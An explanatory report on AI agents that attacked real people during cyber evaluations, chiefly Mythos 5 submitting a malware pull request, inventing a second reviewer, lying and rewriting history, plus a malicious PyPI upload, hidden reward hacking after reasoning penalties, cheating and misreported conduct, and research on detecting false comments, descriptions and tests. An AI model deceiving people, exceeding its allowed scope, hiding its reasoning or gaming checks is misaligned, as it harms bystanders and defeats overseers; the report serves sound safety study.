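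Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the pull request while looking for projects to help with, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). He warned on the project's page that the change contained malware. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then supported its own reply from a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, an engineer based in Germany. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for help and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the pull request "for security reasons".

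The institute found out on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and then reviewed all 122, which contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. They counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

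Runs are a better measure of frequency than actions, because AISI says that most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 percent), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (about 3 percent), and none of the 44 runs of the other five models.

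### What was false in each artifact

The code looked like a bug fix, but it would also have installed malicious software. The description omitted this and presented the change as a repair. The agent added that it had reviewed its own work and believed the change was ready to merge. Like the note "All tests pass" on the sorting function that doesn't sort, these statements could mislead a reader even where they were true.

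After Demir raised the alarm, the agent began to lie outright. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces parts of the exchange from the institute's technical report. "Nothing in my PR [pull request] downloads or executes anything," the agent wrote. The second account claimed to have read the code and found no malware, and the first account thanked it for its "independent verification". The code did contain malware, and the review was not independent because the reviewer did not exist. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned the timing so that the two accounts would seem unconnected. The agent also left a fake automated notice telling other AI agents that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged.

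The agent falsified the project's records as well. After the warning, it changed the code, edited its earlier posts and rewrote the history of its changes. It said the malware was accidentally left over from private testing. Entrants to the Underhanded C Contest earned extra points for bugs that they could likewise pass off as honest mistakes. The agent's excuse failed, perhaps because Demir had already run the code.

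### The conditions of the test

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents therefore did not break out of anything. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, instructions it had not previously thought necessary for models with safety training.

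Some of the task prompts were also wrong. Agents on the harder of the two networks received the instructions for the other one. According to Gooding, in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs these instructions prohibited the intended way into the network, so the agent had reason to think that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, but notes that this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

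Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in such a setup attacked real targets. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell sees the behavior as a form of reward hacking and worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, takes it more seriously. He suspects the problem is hard to fix, because several companies' models behave like this even though the companies stand to gain billions by preventing it.

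Mitchell's point explains the hacking better than the lying, because the task called for breaking into a simulated network but not for deceiving a student in Texas. Even so, the agent's aim came from the task, as it does in test-gaming, and only the method was sabotage.

AISI warns against reading too much into a small number of events under very specific conditions, and says it cannot tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later found that Mythos 5 often reasons, on invalid grounds, that its targets are simulated.

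In August, the institute found no evidence that the incident had caused harm, and in October AISI (2026) stated that it had caused none. The agent did, however, briefly have access to the isolated environment in which Demir ran its code. In another run, according to Gooding, an agent's code ran in at least 53 closed-off systems at GitHub, though the institute found no sign that it got any further. The institute could not establish whether the developers had opened the files the agent sent them.

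The institute judged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. Demir found the pull request more or less by chance, and it is unclear whether the maintainer would have spotted the malware without him. The institute has started searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behavior, and it no longer gives its cyber tests open internet access by default.

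### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organizations during its tests. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents on July 30. In August it found the fourth, from January, in a set of runs that the first search had missed. Anthropic (2026) assessed all four in September.

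All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Across four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. An internal research model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it realized they were real. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record.

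Only the incident with Mythos 5 involved deceptive software that strangers could install. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the exercise, in which a made-up company's setup instructions told new programmers to install a certain package (a ready-made piece of software) from PyPI. PyPI, the public index that supplies most Python software, had no package of that name. Mythos 5 created one containing harmful code and uploaded it, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it.

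The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The harmful code took login details from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database. The model had no information about this company when it uploaded the package. PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

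In July, Anthropic considered these events closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, since the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. It now blames the models as well as the open connection. But it found no aims beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. The British incident was worse in the last two respects, since the agent tried to hide evidence and agents in separate runs shared accounts.

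Anthropic also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe or worse.

This suggests that serious attacks over the internet were very rare in the work that Anthropic searched, if Claude judges other Claude models reliably. The search has little bearing on how often models write false comments or hollow tests in ordinary projects, because it covered only transcripts with signs of internet access. Attacks were also common in a simulated exercise that Anthropic built, which could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30 percent.

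### The XZ Utils backdoor

The package stayed on PyPI for an hour, and the code for myNetwork never got into the project. A human attacker got much further in 2024 with XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included with most versions of Linux.

Someone using the name Jia Tan ran the campaign for more than two years, starting in 2021. Other accounts, which investigators suspect were also fake, pressured the project's maintainer, who eventually gave Jia Tan the power to approve changes. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would let anyone with a particular secret key take control of an affected computer.

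The backdoor worked through OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. OpenSSH does not normally use XZ Utils, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that made it load part of XZ Utils. This made XZ Utils a dependency, a piece of software that another program relies on, although OpenSSH's developers had not chosen it.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on March 29, 2024, after investigating why remote logins were using more computing power than they should. By then the backdoor had reached development versions of major Linux distributions, but few computers in everyday use. Alex Stamos, a computer scientist, said that if it had stayed hidden, its makers would have had a master key to hundreds of millions of computers. In August 2025, 17 months after Freund's discovery, researchers at the security company Binarly found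 at least 35 packaged copies of Linux software on a public download site that still contained the backdoor.

Both the XZ attacker and the Mythos 5 agent used invented people to pressure a maintainer into trusting them. The XZ attacker spent years on this, whereas the agent's whole run lasted a day and a half and made a student suspicious. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a security researcher who spoke to Reuters, expects that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts. Gooding adds that maintainers who are already short of time may struggle if agents target many projects at once. Both are forecasts, and no agent is yet known to have kept up a deception for as long as the XZ attacker did.

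### How the harm depends on the artifact

Harmful code can do damage even if nobody believes anything false about it. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it, whereas code takes effect as soon as a computer runs it, with whatever permissions the user has. The security company's malware scanner exposed its own login details because it had to install the package to examine it.

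Code also spreads without anyone passing it on deliberately. Gooding argues that package indexes suit attackers because new releases flow automatically to programmers' computers, testing systems and other programs, so the attacker doesn't have to find each victim. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages and so benefits from this argument. However, investigators did count the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package and the 53 at GitHub, while the hundreds of millions of computers in the XZ case are an estimate of what might have happened.

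Careless code can spread in the same way. If the web framework Django had adopted the insecure password check that an agent wrote in the SusVibes tests, every website that used it would have had the flaw. If a chatbot had suggested the same code to one programmer, the flaw might have ended up on a single site.

A hollow test, one that passes whatever the code does, harms nobody on the day it enters a project. Suppose that a sorting function works but has only a hollow test. A year later, an agent breaks the function while trying to make it faster. The test passes, the maintainer sees a green tick, and the broken function goes in. The harm depends on two things going wrong:

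chance of harm = chance of a later fault × chance that no other check catches it

If the function has a 20 percent chance of breaking in a given year, and other checks would catch half of such faults, there is a 10 percent chance that a fault gets through that year. A good test might have reduced that chance to nearly zero. Someone who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer may find out fairly soon that it was wrong, but the hollow test gives the same false assurance after every change.

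These percentages are invented. Pasternak and colleagues counted hollow tests but did not track how many faults later got through in those projects, so the size of the delayed harm is open to debate.

False documentation remains after the exchange that produced it and misleads any person or agent who later relies on it. Even a small error can matter. The made-up company's setup instructions named a package that didn't exist, and after Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code under that name, anyone who followed the instructions would have installed it. Real manuals can contain the same mistake.

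Agents do act on text they find. In the institute's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the accounts and used them. The directions they followed worked, so this is evidence that written instructions influence agents, but not that false instructions have done harm. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn showed that documentation tends to stay out of date once an agent has neglected it, but they did not measure how many people it misled.

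A false description mainly affects one review. Of all the artifacts, it is the most like a false answer in conversation, because someone reads it, may doubt it and can ask about it. Reviewers can also check it against the code, as Demir did. A false description that doesn't get its change accepted mostly wastes reviewers' time, and Gong and colleagues linked mismatched descriptions to slower merging. If the description gets harmful code accepted, it can lead to as much harm as that code can do.

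No investigation of these incidents measured the harm from false answers and false artifacts on the same scale. The argument that artifacts do more harm rests on how software runs and spreads, and on a few counted examples. But a popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people, some of whom will copy it into programs and manuals. Nobody can withdraw an answer that people have already read, whereas PyPI took down the malicious package within about an hour. Withdrawing software does not remove every copy, though, and the XZ backdoor was still available for download more than a year after the project published a clean version.

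## Whether intent can be read from the code or the model's reasoning

In the SusVibes tests, an agent wrote a password check whose timing could reveal which usernames exist. This was probably an oversight, but a model optimizing only to pass tests would write the same line if no test measured timing. An attacker could train a model to write it for one chosen project, and a model with a harmful aim of its own could choose it because it looks accidental. The line and its repair would be the same in all four cases.

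The cause still matters because it affects whether to expect more faults, and where. A careless agent leaves faults wherever nobody made it check, so a team can review a sample of its work and estimate how many remain. If the agent games tests, the faults will mostly be in code the tests don't cover. A poisoned model may write sound code in one project and flawed code in another that meets the attacker's trigger condition, so fixing the flawed line without replacing the model does little to prevent more flaws. A saboteur's faults would be wherever reviewers rarely look, so a random sample could easily miss them.

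### What a single fault can show

Evidence helps to separate two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Bayes' rule expresses this as a formula:

odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sabotage ÷ chance of the evidence if error)

Suppose a team puts the odds that a given flaw is sabotage at 1 to 1,000. If saboteurs and careless agents write the faulty password check equally often, finding it doesn't change those odds. A saboteur can deliberately keep the odds almost unchanged by copying common mistakes, as entrants to the Underhanded C Contest tried to do. Now suppose the team also finds a note in which the agent planned to hide the leak. If saboteurs write such notes 1,000 times as often as careless agents do, the odds become even.

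A pattern across many pieces of code can also be evidence about intent, but finding one takes a lot of code. CrowdStrike collected about 30,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and found that some politically sensitive phrases made its code less secure, but could not determine the cause. A maintainer reviewing one pull request has much less evidence. Other evidence has to come from what the model wrote while working, how it answers questions about the code, or what it does when someone reruns the task.

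### Written reasoning and Google's accidental penalty

Written reasoning sometimes comes close to settling whether a model acted deliberately. In the July 2026 incident, a summary of Mythos 5's reasoning showed the model planning when its fake accounts should post so that they would seem unconnected, which carelessness doesn't explain. But such evidence exists only if the model writes its plans down, and training can teach it not to.

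*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

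*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report that gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any production model. Solution features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26 percent more common during training. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking.

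The 61 percent drop is in hacking-related terms, so it exaggerates how far the model stopped disclosing its hacks. If the number of hacks rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of which the model didn't mention, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which it didn't mention. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was cheating far less, when it was probably cheating more.

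The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much weaker the reasoning became as evidence. Suppose that half of a model's solutions are hacks and that the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions hacking. A solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking then has about a 10 percent chance of being a hack if 11.2 percent of hacks are silent, and about a 27 percent chance if 36.4 percent are. Such reasoning is still evidence that the solution is honest, but weaker evidence. Reasoning that openly describes a plan to deceive keeps its value as evidence, since a penalty on such talk gives a model no reason to invent it.

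Anthropic has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought, or written reasoning) criticizes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of reasoning texts to the reward function. The error affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, three of the four models that the UK AI Security Institute tested for sabotage of safety research. The damage would depend on what the reward function penalized.

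Some models may not need such training to keep their plans out of their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. A preview version of the model was also the only one that schemed in Google DeepMind's tests on real research projects. Harmless-looking reasoning from such a model deserves less trust, although being able to control its reasoning doesn't mean the model uses that ability to hide anything.

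### Asking the model

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how models responded when the institute asked about their conduct. Five models had worked on hacking exercises with rules that limited what they could do. The institute counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or fell outside the task. No prompt encouraged the models to cheat. An LLM monitor searched the records for cheating, and the institute treats its counts as minimums because it may have missed some cases.

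Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated. Over 475 runs per model, the rates were 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Each model therefore cheated in only 37 to 67 runs, which left few cases for studying how it answered afterwards.

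The models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They were not always concealing it, since they often reported the action accurately but called it allowed. UK AISI thinks this may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview each called such actions acceptable in some answers and unacceptable in others.

A denial is weak evidence about intent, because a careless agent that never noticed a fault will deny it, and so will an agent that is hiding one. An admission is more useful, but it may show only what the agent did.

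The institute also read the reasoning of the three models for which it had full access, and often found no mention of the cheating. Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning to write at each step, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases, the reasoning addressed whether an action would count as cheating, and the model then took that action.

### Replaying the July attack

Researchers can test a model's explanation by replaying the episode. In July, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer it was attacking was a "persona", an invented character in the exercise. If it attacked because of that mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in the first of two investigations published on October 23, 2026.

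During a long task, an agent's record becomes too long for the model to process, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers cut off the July record just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and produced such a summary. They replaced misleading words like "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer. Another model made up the results of its commands, so nothing reached the internet.

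With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions, which gave facts implying that the attack was prohibited. The researchers counted preparing for a harmful action as continuing. When they also added an explicit prohibition, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

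Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the other models.

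Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they compared. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited as evidence a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Some arguments were circular. In 17 percent of answers, for example, it reasoned that a responsible exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

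Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that settles on whatever conclusion lets the task go ahead. Less capable Claude models made fewer invalid arguments, so lack of ability doesn't explain it. All the invalid arguments also supported the same conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated. In runs with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 gave that answer more often as the task went on, with no new evidence for it.

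The shared direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it seems because the maintainer really was a person. A sloppy argument for that conclusion would still have reached the right answer and might have gone unnoticed. A better test would include cases where the target is simulated but treating it as real would make the model's task easier. If the errors then pointed the other way, convenience would be the likely cause. If not, Mythos 5 might be too ready to think that things are simulated.

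The replay also shares the weakness of a continuation test, because it starts from a record in which the attack is already under way. The institute's second experiment mostly avoids this problem. It put eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attacks on the permitted target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models each did so in 1 percent or less.

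GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise treating bad behavior as important evidence, even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 attacked real people in July while stating that it was in a simulation. OpenAI also found that its models treated real work as simulated in 0.76 percent of some internal traffic.

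Motivated reasoning may make intent harder to read than silence does, because it supplies an innocent explanation. After one of its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that its monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, since the model's reasoning justified them.

### Why newer Claude models attacked less

Anthropic published its own investigation on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities to pressure the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two teams had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had worked separately. The institute is giving the evaluation organization METR access to the transcripts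 for an independent review.

In the 100 exercises, the newer Claude models attempted delivery far less often, at rates of 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic credits better training. The institute accepts that training may have helped but says it cannot rule out that the models behaved better because they recognized the test.

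The institute has good reason for caution. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which tests a model's conduct rather than its skill, in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning in the replay and found that such suspicions generally led it not to attack.

The newer models' stated reasons only partly support Anthropic's view. When these models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, as a well-trained model should. But a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might write the same thing.

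Comparing old models with new ones cannot settle this, because their training and their awareness of being tested changed together. It would help to change only the awareness, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Mythos Preview's internal sense of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, asks for such measurements on the latest models. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

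### Intent or disposition

UK AISI calls an action cheating without necessarily implying deceptive intent. A team could likewise set intent aside and look only at what an agent tends to do under which conditions. The replay partly shows this for Mythos 5. In that situation, the model usually obeyed an explicit prohibition but did not act on facts about who would get hurt. Without deciding whether the model meant harm, a team can put explicit prohibitions in its instructions and restrict the agent's access in case it ignores them.

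A disposition observed in one setting may not carry over to another, and Järviniemi and colleagues studied only hacking exercises. Even within those exercises, a count of bad actions can mislead. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero in the 100 exercises, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Those reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 would attack if it were easier. In the replay, where much of the groundwork was already in place, GPT-5.5 often did attack, while Opus 5.5 did not.

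However, the reasons a model gives don't always predict what it will do. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had also mostly cited harm or scope, but both later attacked in the replay.

A claim about a model's aim is most useful for predicting how the model will act in new situations. If Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task, it should attack outsiders mainly when the permitted routes seem blocked, as they did in July. A model with a hidden aim of its own should sometimes cause harm even when the task is easy. Järviniemi and colleagues think the drive to complete tasks is the more likely explanation, but they call their evidence indirect because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

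Sabotage is deliberate by definition, so calling something sabotage requires some evidence of purpose. An agent's response when someone points out a problem can provide that evidence, even without access to its reasoning. In July, the Mythos 5 agent responded by inventing a second reviewer and rewriting the project's history, which an agent that had made an honest mistake would have little reason to do. A poisoned model might do neither, because the purpose belongs to the person who planted the backdoor. Evidence of that person's purpose is more likely to come from the history of the model and its training data.

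## How well false comments, descriptions and tests are detected

A team can find out that a comment is false by reading or running the code it describes, without knowing why anyone wrote the comment.

Comparing a comment with its code shows only whether the two agree. The comment on the sorting function that stores three answers describes it as sorting any list. An agent could remove that mismatch by rewriting the comment as "Returns stored results for three lists and leaves all others unchanged." The comment would then match the code, but the function still wouldn't sort. Comment and code can also agree but both be wrong from the start if an agent misreads the specification before writing them. To find that kind of error, someone has to check the code against the specification.

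### Asking a model whether they conflict

The simplest way to detect a false comment is to have a model judge whether the comment and the code conflict. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, trained a classifier for Java methods that reads the old code, the new code and the existing comment, and judges whether the change has made the comment false.

On 2,130 test cases, half of them mismatches, the specially trained model had a precision of 89.8 percent (the share of its flags that were right) and a recall of 89.3 percent (the share of mismatches it flagged). GPT-4o, which got a few similar examples but no special training, reached 84.8 and 80.9 percent, and the older GPT-3.5 reached only 70.7 and 49.2 percent. All these models are now out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

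The labels behind such scores can also be unreliable. Earlier researchers assumed that if a programmer updated a comment along with the code, the old comment had become false. Zhong and colleagues checked 600 of these supposed mismatches by hand and found that 45.67 percent were not mismatches. In most of those cases, the programmer had only added or removed some detail. The team cleaned the data with a vote of three language models, one of them GPT-4o, so the new scores partly measure agreement with those models.

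This method can find comments that programmers forgot to update. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen and Bui, 2025) presents a newer checker aimed at the same problem. But a coding agent often writes a function and its comment together. If the comment is false when it is first written, there is no earlier version to compare it with, so these scores don't apply.

Wrong documentation is much harder to detect without the earlier version. In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 71 Java methods with wrong documentation and on the same methods after their developers had corrected it. Depending on the prompt, 53 to 59 percent of the methods it flagged did have wrong documentation, compared with the 50 percent expected from random flagging. The model flagged more methods when asked whether the code and documentation were consistent than when asked whether there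 was an inconsistency, although the questions are equivalent.

### Running the code

Reading a method can fail to reveal that its documentation is false when the relevant code is elsewhere. Kiecker and colleagues give an example from Apache Commons Lang, a popular Java library, where one method checks whether a text begins with any of several words. Its documentation wrongly stated that the check ignored capitalization. The comparison happened several function calls deeper, and GPT-4.1-mini usually missed the error. Running the method on "HELLO World!" and "hell" reveals the error because it returns false.

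In *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025), a tool called EvoSuite runs each method and writes tests that record its output, and GPT-3.5 then judges whether that output fits the documentation. In one example, the researchers planted a fault in a method that should have returned "line" when given "line.separator". It returned "ine" instead, and EvoSuite's test recorded "ine" as the expected result. The researchers gave the model each test five times, and five more times with the assertion reversed. A model that understands the documentation should give opposite answers to the two versions.

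The data consisted of 9,482 tests from five Java projects, and half of the tests recorded faulty output. Precision was 72 percent and recall 48 percent. Counting only cases in which the model's answers agreed more strongly raised precision to 93 percent but lowered recall to 20 percent.

In most cases the answers canceled out or the model gave no definite answer, which Lee and colleagues attribute to documentation too vague to judge against. They also examined 21 faulty outputs that the model had confidently accepted. It accepted 16 of them because of poor reasoning, such as concluding that one half is less than one third, and GPT-4 did better on those. A stronger model can get the arithmetic right, but it can't check an output against documentation that doesn't specify the result.

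CASCADE, a tool built by Kiecker and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. A language model lists the behaviors described in the documentation and writes a test for each, about eight per method. The tool runs these tests on the existing code. A failure may mean that the documentation is false or that the model wrote a bad test. To distinguish these cases, the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation, without seeing the existing code, and the tool runs the same tests on it. The tool reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the existing code and passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse.

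On the 71 wrong and 71 corrected methods, CASCADE found 15 of the mismatches and raised two false alarms, which is a recall of 21 percent and a precision of 88 percent. Without the second version of the code, it found 41 mismatches but raised 27 false alarms. Kiecker and colleagues chose the stricter setting because developers tend to abandon tools that waste their time.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when most documentation is right. When the researchers made correct methods nine times as common as wrong ones, the tool found the same 15 wrong ones but also raised roughly two dozen false alarms, and precision fell to 39 percent. In nine real projects, where the tool used an older model, 30 of its 74 alarms were right. Thirteen of those were serious enough to report, and the projects have since fixed ten.

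When CASCADE missed a mismatch, it was usually because its tests didn't compile or didn't include the one case that would have exposed the problem. Better models should help with both, but the false alarms are harder to fix. Where the documentation was unclear, the model sometimes made the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new code, so the two agreed even though both were wrong.

### Matching descriptions to changes

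A change description is harder to check by running code, because it describes the difference between two versions and often the reason for the change. Gong and colleagues' score relies on crude signs, such as the types of file that the description mentions. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open-weight models could tell if a description matched its diff.

The descriptions were commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to each saved set of changes. The researchers took 50,000 commits from Apache projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 write false versions of their messages. The false versions used seven kinds of falsehood, such as naming the wrong file, changing "add" to "remove" or inventing a purpose. After filtering, 19,967 false messages and 32,160 true ones remained.

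On average, the models caught 63.8 percent of the false messages and correctly accepted 85.95 percent of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues report these two rates the other way round, but their results for each kind of falsehood fit only this reading. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did best overall, catching 79.9 percent of the false messages. About 82 percent of the messages it flagged were false.

That precision would be much lower in a real project, where false messages would be rarer than the 38 percent in this data. If 2 percent of 1,000 descriptions were false, gpt-oss-20B would catch 16 of the 20 false ones but also flag about 106 of the 980 true ones, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

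False statements of purpose were the hardest to detect. Five of the six models did worse on them than on any other kind, and detection rates ranged from 16 to 67 percent. In one case, a programmer had deleted a debugging line because it could trigger a bug, but the altered message gave improved monitoring as the reason. The false message went undetected with every prompt, probably because the diff shows the deletion but not the reason for it.

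A prompt that walked the models through a reviewer's steps helped some of them. With this prompt, Kimi K2 caught 82 percent of false purposes and 92 percent of false messages overall, but it wrongly flagged 22 percent of true messages, up from 17 percent without the prompt.

### Tests that agree with faulty code

An assertion in a test is also a claim about the right answer. Pasternak and colleagues counted tests that pass whatever the code does. A strict test can also fail to show that the code is correct, if its expected value came from the faulty program. EvoSuite's test that expects "ine" will pass as long as the fault remains. It will fail when someone repairs the method, which will make the repair look like the mistake.

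Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a language model writes such tests. They took 145 past pull requests from three scientific and data-analysis projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests didn't detect. They then had the model write tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version, and ran each test on both the faulty and correct versions.

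Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent did the opposite and exposed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of the tests that enforced a fault still did so.

Much of this comes from the procedure, which Charoosaei and colleagues copied from existing test-writing tools. The model could revise each test up to six times until it passed. That makes sense if the code is right, but if the code is wrong, it turns a test that correctly fails into one that passes on incorrect behavior.

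Other procedures may avoid the problem. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) describes *TestAgent*, a system that keeps a failing test if the failure looks genuine. The researchers checked 167 such tests by hand, and 154 pointed to real bugs. Another option is to hide the code from the model. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results from a plain-language requirement alone, and these results followed the requirement more closely than the program. That study covered only ten bugs, and its method needs a clear enough requirement.

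### Whether programmers notice a wrong assertion

A July 2026 experiment suggests that reviewers can't be relied on to catch a wrong expected value when they read a test. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct. They could assume that the functions worked.

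The participants recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. Experienced programmers showed no sign of doing better.

The hardest example was a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion checked for a result that kept any repeats from the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion fails unless it returns two. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

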